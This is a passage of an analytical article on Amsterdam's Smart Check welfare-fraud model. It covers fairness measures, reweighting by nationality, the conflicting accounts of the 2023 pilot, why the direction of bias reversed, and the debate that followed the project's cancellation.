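The city judged fairness by the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It wanted these shares to be equal so that no group bore more of the burden of needless investigations. The gap was 4 percentage points by this measure, but 18 points among people who were not investigation-worthy. The city's measure gives a smaller gap because only those people could be wrongly flagged, and they made up a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants fared worse by the last measure in the table, the share of flags that were wrong. The city rejected that measure because it saw it as a test of efficiency more than of harm to vulnerable groups.

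### Reweighting by nationality

To correct the bias, the city gave more weight to Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy and to non-Western applicants labelled not investigation-worthy, and less weight to the other two combinations. Like Blum and Stangl's version of reweighting, this brings the groups' weighted rates of investigation-worthy labels closer together and depends on the assumption that the recorded difference is wrong.

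Based on the rates in the table, if the two groups were equally large, bringing both to a rate of 53.5% would multiply the odds of being investigation-worthy by about 0.77 for non-Dutch applicants and 1.30 for Dutch ones. In a model that separated the groups perfectly, keeping the threshold at 0.56 would have the same effect as using the original model with a threshold of 0.62 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.50 for Dutch ones. Smart Check didn't have nationality as an input, so the change could affect its scores only through proxies for nationality. Some people would therefore have gained or lost because they resembled members of the other group.

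In the city's internal tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, as intended. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained.

Full-time parents had been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened this gap. The city later said it had not checked for bias by parenthood. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially, as one would expect, because a stricter standard for flagging one group leaves mostly its clearest cases.

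Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed whenever the groups' true rates differ. When they differ, an imperfect model can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but more informative inputs could narrow several gaps together.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) uses simulations to work out when reweighting is suitable. Reweighting may work well when two groups should receive positive predictions at the same rate and there is evidence that bias has led to too many for one group and too few for the other. Amsterdam had evidence of unequal errors, but no evidence that the two groups should be flagged equally often. The harms fall mostly on small groups with a high rate of the outcome, and overall accuracy doesn't reveal them. The paper therefore recommends checking each group's error rates before and after reweighting.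 Amsterdam did this for nationality and several other characteristics, but not for parenthood.

### The live pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the city's own pages list April as the starting month. The table shows which group had the larger share of wrong flags at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
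|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| First version, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, in tests | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The journalists and the city disagree about how well the model performed. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while their chance of finding something barely changed from the caseworkers' process. If so, needless investigations must have increased too. The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the model appeared to perform better. The two may have measured results at different stages, since an employee screened the flagged applications before any full investigation. The model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during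 the pilot, so there was no direct comparison on the same applications.

The journalists report that the bias had reversed, but the city's evaluation was inconclusive about whether the model discriminated. Both could be right, because a measured difference in 1,600 applications may be due to chance. Suppose there were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap of 2.2 points would be within its 95% margin of error of about 3 points. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, the gap would just exceed its margin of error. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged in both cases, so that figure alone doesn't show whether the difference could be due to chance.

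Another weakness of the journalists' figures is that the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test records when it reran parts of its analysis. The new results for the reweighted model also differed slightly from those in the city's bias report, although the conclusions were the same.

### Why the direction of bias changed

The model flagged too many people because it learned from records in which about half the cases were investigation-worthy, then scored a population in which far fewer were. In data with equal numbers of both outcomes, a reliable score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an applicant is investigation-worthy. If only 7% of applicants are investigation-worthy and nothing else changes, the same score means about a 9% chance. The threshold would have to be 0.93 to flag only people more likely than not to be investigation-worthy. The 7% is a rough estimate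 of the true rate, because it counts the people caseworkers flagged, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

This change in the overall rate doesn't explain why the bias reversed. Suppose that, with the recorded rates in the earlier table, reweighting had led the model to wrongly flag 15% of each nationality group. Among people with nothing to investigate, the model would then flag 37% of non-Dutch applicants and 28% of Dutch ones. If those rates held and 93% of each group had nothing to investigate, it would wrongly flag 35% of all non-Dutch applicants and 26% of all Dutch ones, a bias in the opposite direction from the pilot result. To produce the pilot result, the applicants would have to differ from the training population in some other way, for example in their incomes or housing.

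Reweighting could explain the reversal for nationality, because too strong a correction would harm Dutch applicants. But the gap between men and women also reversed in the pilot, even though reweighting had left the bias against men in place when the city tested it. That reversal must have had another cause, perhaps a change in the applicants or in the investigators' judgments, or chance, and the same cause could also have affected the result for nationality.

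Investigators decided which flags counted as wrong, so their mistakes could distort the measured bias. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants from groups of equal size, and 60 in each group have done nothing wrong. If investigators wrongly find fault with 10 of the 60 non-Dutch applicants, the records will contain 50 wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants and 60 for Dutch applicants. The model will seem biased against Dutch applicants even though it treated both groups alike and the investigators were harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The same error could explain why caseworkers had seemed biased against Dutch applicants before Smart Check existed.

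This is only one possible explanation. Staff had also judged whether the flags were right in the earlier tests, and they found more wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants. Unlike the investigations in the pilot, those checks had no consequences, and staff may have judged differently when an applicant's benefits were at stake.

The difference in the original labels is just as hard to explain. The 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants could mean that they made more mistakes in their applications, perhaps because the rules or language were unfamiliar, or that investigators judged them more harshly. It could also arise if caseworkers required stronger evidence before sending non-Dutch applicants for investigation. The group would then look riskier than it was, even though caseworkers had been more lenient towards it.

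Three further checks could have separated these explanations:

- Investigators could have examined a random sample of applications, including some that neither the model nor a caseworker had flagged. This would have shown how often each group's applications contained errors and removed the effect of selective investigation, at the cost of bothering people with no reason to be under suspicion.
- A second team could have judged the same files with names and nationalities removed. Differences between the two sets of judgments would have been evidence of label bias.
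- The city could have compared the original and reweighted versions on the same pilot applications, which would have isolated the effect of reweighting. Staff would have needed to check applications flagged by either version.

The published figures are enough to distinguish the model's contribution to the first version's bias from the labels' contribution. They are also strong evidence that the threshold didn't suit the pilot population, but they aren't enough to determine whether the labels were fair or why the bias changed direction.

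### Whether the city should have built it

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

Some of the people who worked on Smart Check thought the city had ended it too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that ending the project meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their argument is strongest where the city can measure and correct bias more easily in a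 model than in its caseworkers. The pilot only partly supports that argument, because the city had measured the model's bias carefully and still couldn't say whether the model discriminated.

In March 2022, before there were any pilot results, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop the project. It considered the use of personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model was also meant to flag honest mistakes, so it might find more cases than the 3% suggests, but most applicants would still have their data analysed without having done anything wrong. In response to the criticism, the city removed some inputs, including age, but went ahead with the pilot.

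Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. This is hard to check because such groups are small. If the 1,600 pilot applications were divided evenly by sex, migration background and parenthood, there would be eight groups of 200. If 10% of one group were wrongly flagged, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

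De Zwart's more basic objection was that a government shouldn't use data about people's past to judge behaviour it can't predict. Better labels or a higher threshold wouldn't answer this objection. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Amnesty International wants public bodies to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now and a legal ban on their use in government, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would permit the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender, according to the Pulitzer Center account.

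A month before the project ended, Amsterdam's executive rejected a general ban on algorithms, writing that giving them up entirely was neither possible nor desirable and citing uses such as checking parking payments (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). But Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on the project, said in 2025 that the city would not try AI on welfare applications again. Caseworkers were again choosing whom to investigate, and the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias in their decisions.
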